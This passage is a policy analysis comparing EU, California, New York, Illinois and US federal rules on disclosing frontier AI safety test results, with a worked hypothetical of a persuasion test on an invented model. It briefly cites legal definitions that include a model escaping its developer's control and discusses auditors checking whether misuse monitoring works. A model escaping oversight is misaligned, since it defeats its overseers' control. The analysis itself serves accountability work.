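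The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definitions, transparency report and grounds for redaction as California's law. As in California, developers must describe and justify redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for a second or later violation. Large developers must also describe their safety frameworks "in detail", a phrase that California's law doesn't include.

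The more important difference may be that New York is creating an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to apply its law. Large developers will pay for the office and file a statement with it listing their ownership and contacts. The office can issue regulations, and may consider requiring companies to report or publish additional information. It could therefore ask for the number of test questions or the human baseline without new legislation.

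In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require an annual independent audit of whether large developers comply with its AI safety law, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Developers must publish redacted versions of the audit reports, as the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* explains. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit requirement won't apply until 2028.

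| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Companies that sign and have a model with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| What | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | A transparency report and, from large developers, a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The same, with the framework described "in detail" |
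| When | No date for the summary, but the AI Office gets the full report by launch | By the time the model is available to others | The same, from 1 January 2027 |
| What the company may remove | Material that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Material it must remove to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law | The same |
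| Must it explain removals? | No | Yes, as far as the reason for the redaction allows | Yes, on the same terms |
| Who sees the rest | The AI Office | Nobody automatically, but the developer keeps it for five years | The same |
| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

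The European rules require companies to give a regulator far more evidence than the American state laws do, but the state laws better inform the public about what is missing. The two approaches are compatible, since a company operating in both places could send the AI Office its full results and use California's wording to explain the redactions in the public version.

### Federal testing without publication

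In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration had finished a testing framework by the beginning of August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but kept it confidential, so outsiders didn't know what standards the models had to meet. Participation is voluntary, and neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose whether a model was tested.

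The public knows about one review because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". His statement did not include the testers' findings. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to publish the framework. A full list of hazardous test questions should stay secret, but the purpose of the tests, the kinds of risk they cover and the names of the models could usually be public without helping an attacker. Under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, these would normally belong in the public tier.

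California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. If a federal agency counts as an outside evaluator, a company might have to disclose the agency's involvement, even though the federal framework allows it not to. This is uncertain because the law doesn't define what counts as an outside evaluator.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of oversight:

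- internal controls that monitor the abilities and behaviour of their models
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The auditors report to the company's board. The terms in Business Standard's *US AI accord* include no common auditor, no single testing method and no duty to publish findings. The auditors also check whether the company's controls and monitoring work, which is a separate question from what the model can do. If an auditor found that a monitoring system had missed most attempts to misuse a model, the auditor would have to tell only the company.

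Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a fair description, since the agreement has no outside enforcement. Still, a board that has received an auditor's written warning can't easily claim ignorance later. The companies also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

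Business Standard reports that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Those standards could include a short public statement from each auditor, like the attestations STREAM recommends, but the Accord doesn't require one.

### One manipulation result under each set of rules

Suppose the invented company tests how well Model B can influence financial decisions. It recruits 3,000 volunteers, and half of them chat with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Of these, 30% move imaginary savings into a risky fund, compared with 20% of those who read a leaflet. In the same test with Model A, 22% moved their savings. The company has revenue above $500 million, trained Model B with more than 10²⁶ operations, sells it in Europe and the United States, and has signed the EU Code and the Accord.

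| Rules | What the government receives | What the public must receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | All the figures, the method, the comparison with Model A and at least five randomly chosen conversations | A high-level description, if a summary is necessary, possibly without any figures |
| SB 53 | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| RAISE Act | Probably nothing, unless the new office asks for more | Probably nothing, unless the new office asks for more |
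| Federal testing framework | Unknown, because the framework is confidential | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Nothing, since auditors report to the board | Nothing |

The state laws probably wouldn't cover this result because of how they define catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few specific things, such as giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control, and manipulation isn't one of them.

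Some forms of manipulation could still qualify. The list includes acts without meaningful human oversight that would be extortion or theft if a person committed them. Theft includes obtaining property by false pretences, so a model that ran a huge investment scam by itself could meet the definition. A model that a fraudster used to write persuasive messages probably wouldn't, because a person would be directing it. A model that shifted millions of votes without causing injury or financial loss probably wouldn't either.

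The company could choose to include manipulation in the framework it publishes under SB 53, as Google DeepMind does in its safety framework. A large developer can face a penalty for not following its published framework, so the company might then have to run the tests it promised. But the law defines these frameworks as plans for managing catastrophic risks, and a company could argue that any other promise in them isn't enforceable. That uncertainty gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave manipulation out.

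The five random conversations that the EU Code calls for raise the same privacy problem that led the AI Security Institute to withhold most of its persuasion transcripts. Sending the conversations to a regulator in confidence is less risky than publishing them, but volunteers should know before they take part that officials may read what they write.

If Model B scored slightly lower, at 21% to Model A's 22%, the company might use this and a few automated benchmarks to argue that Model B is similarly safe. If the AI Office accepted the argument for every risk, the company wouldn't have to publish a summary. The public would then miss the useful finding that neither model is much more persuasive than a leaflet.

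### What remains untested

Anthropic and OpenAI have published frameworks to comply with these laws, but no penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December, and no court seems to have ruled on when a redaction is "necessary". The RAISE Act isn't in force yet, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Because full model reports go to the AI Office in confidence, outsiders can't tell how often companies have relied on the "similarly safe" exemption.

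SB 53 limits the grounds for redaction, but only in documents that a company publishes to comply with the law. The best-known redactions of 2026 are in Anthropic's risk reports, which Anthropic publishes under its own, looser policy. If a company puts little in its legally required report and much more in a voluntary one, the strict rule covers only the less informative document.

The penalty for breaking a framework is also uncertain. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and the vague wording of most frameworks gives regulators little to verify. A precise promise therefore creates more legal risk than a vague one. The law would work better if regulators set a minimum level of detail, which New York's office may have the power to do.

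Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases because the law lacks a robust requirement for third-party verification. It cites the California expert report that preceded the law and used the tobacco industry to show that companies can mislead the public even when evidence exists. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them.

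Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 but would prefer a federal standard. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. This is less of a problem for publication because California's and New York's requirements overlap, so one transparency report could probably satisfy both. Illinois's audit requirement is a larger additional burden.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, takes a similar view. It presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, with companies designing their own safety practices and public bodies verifying their claims. It also argues that California needs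 to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives those incident reports.

California has started to introduce the missing checks. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one creating a framework for independent AI audits and the other a state register of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November the state recommended further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

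### What a federal law could change

A federal law could strengthen or weaken these duties. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could end California's transparency reports by overriding state rules, even if the national law required less of companies. Newsom wants Congress to do more, and called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the audit laws, CBS News reports.

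A national law could also replace the voluntary access that federal testers have now. Officials with the power to block a release could demand the prompts, raw answers and failed tests that companies leave out of their public reports. But giving evidence to a regulator doesn't make it public, as the EU Code shows. Readers would benefit only if Congress also required a published reason for each decision and an explanation of anything the regulator or the company had removed.
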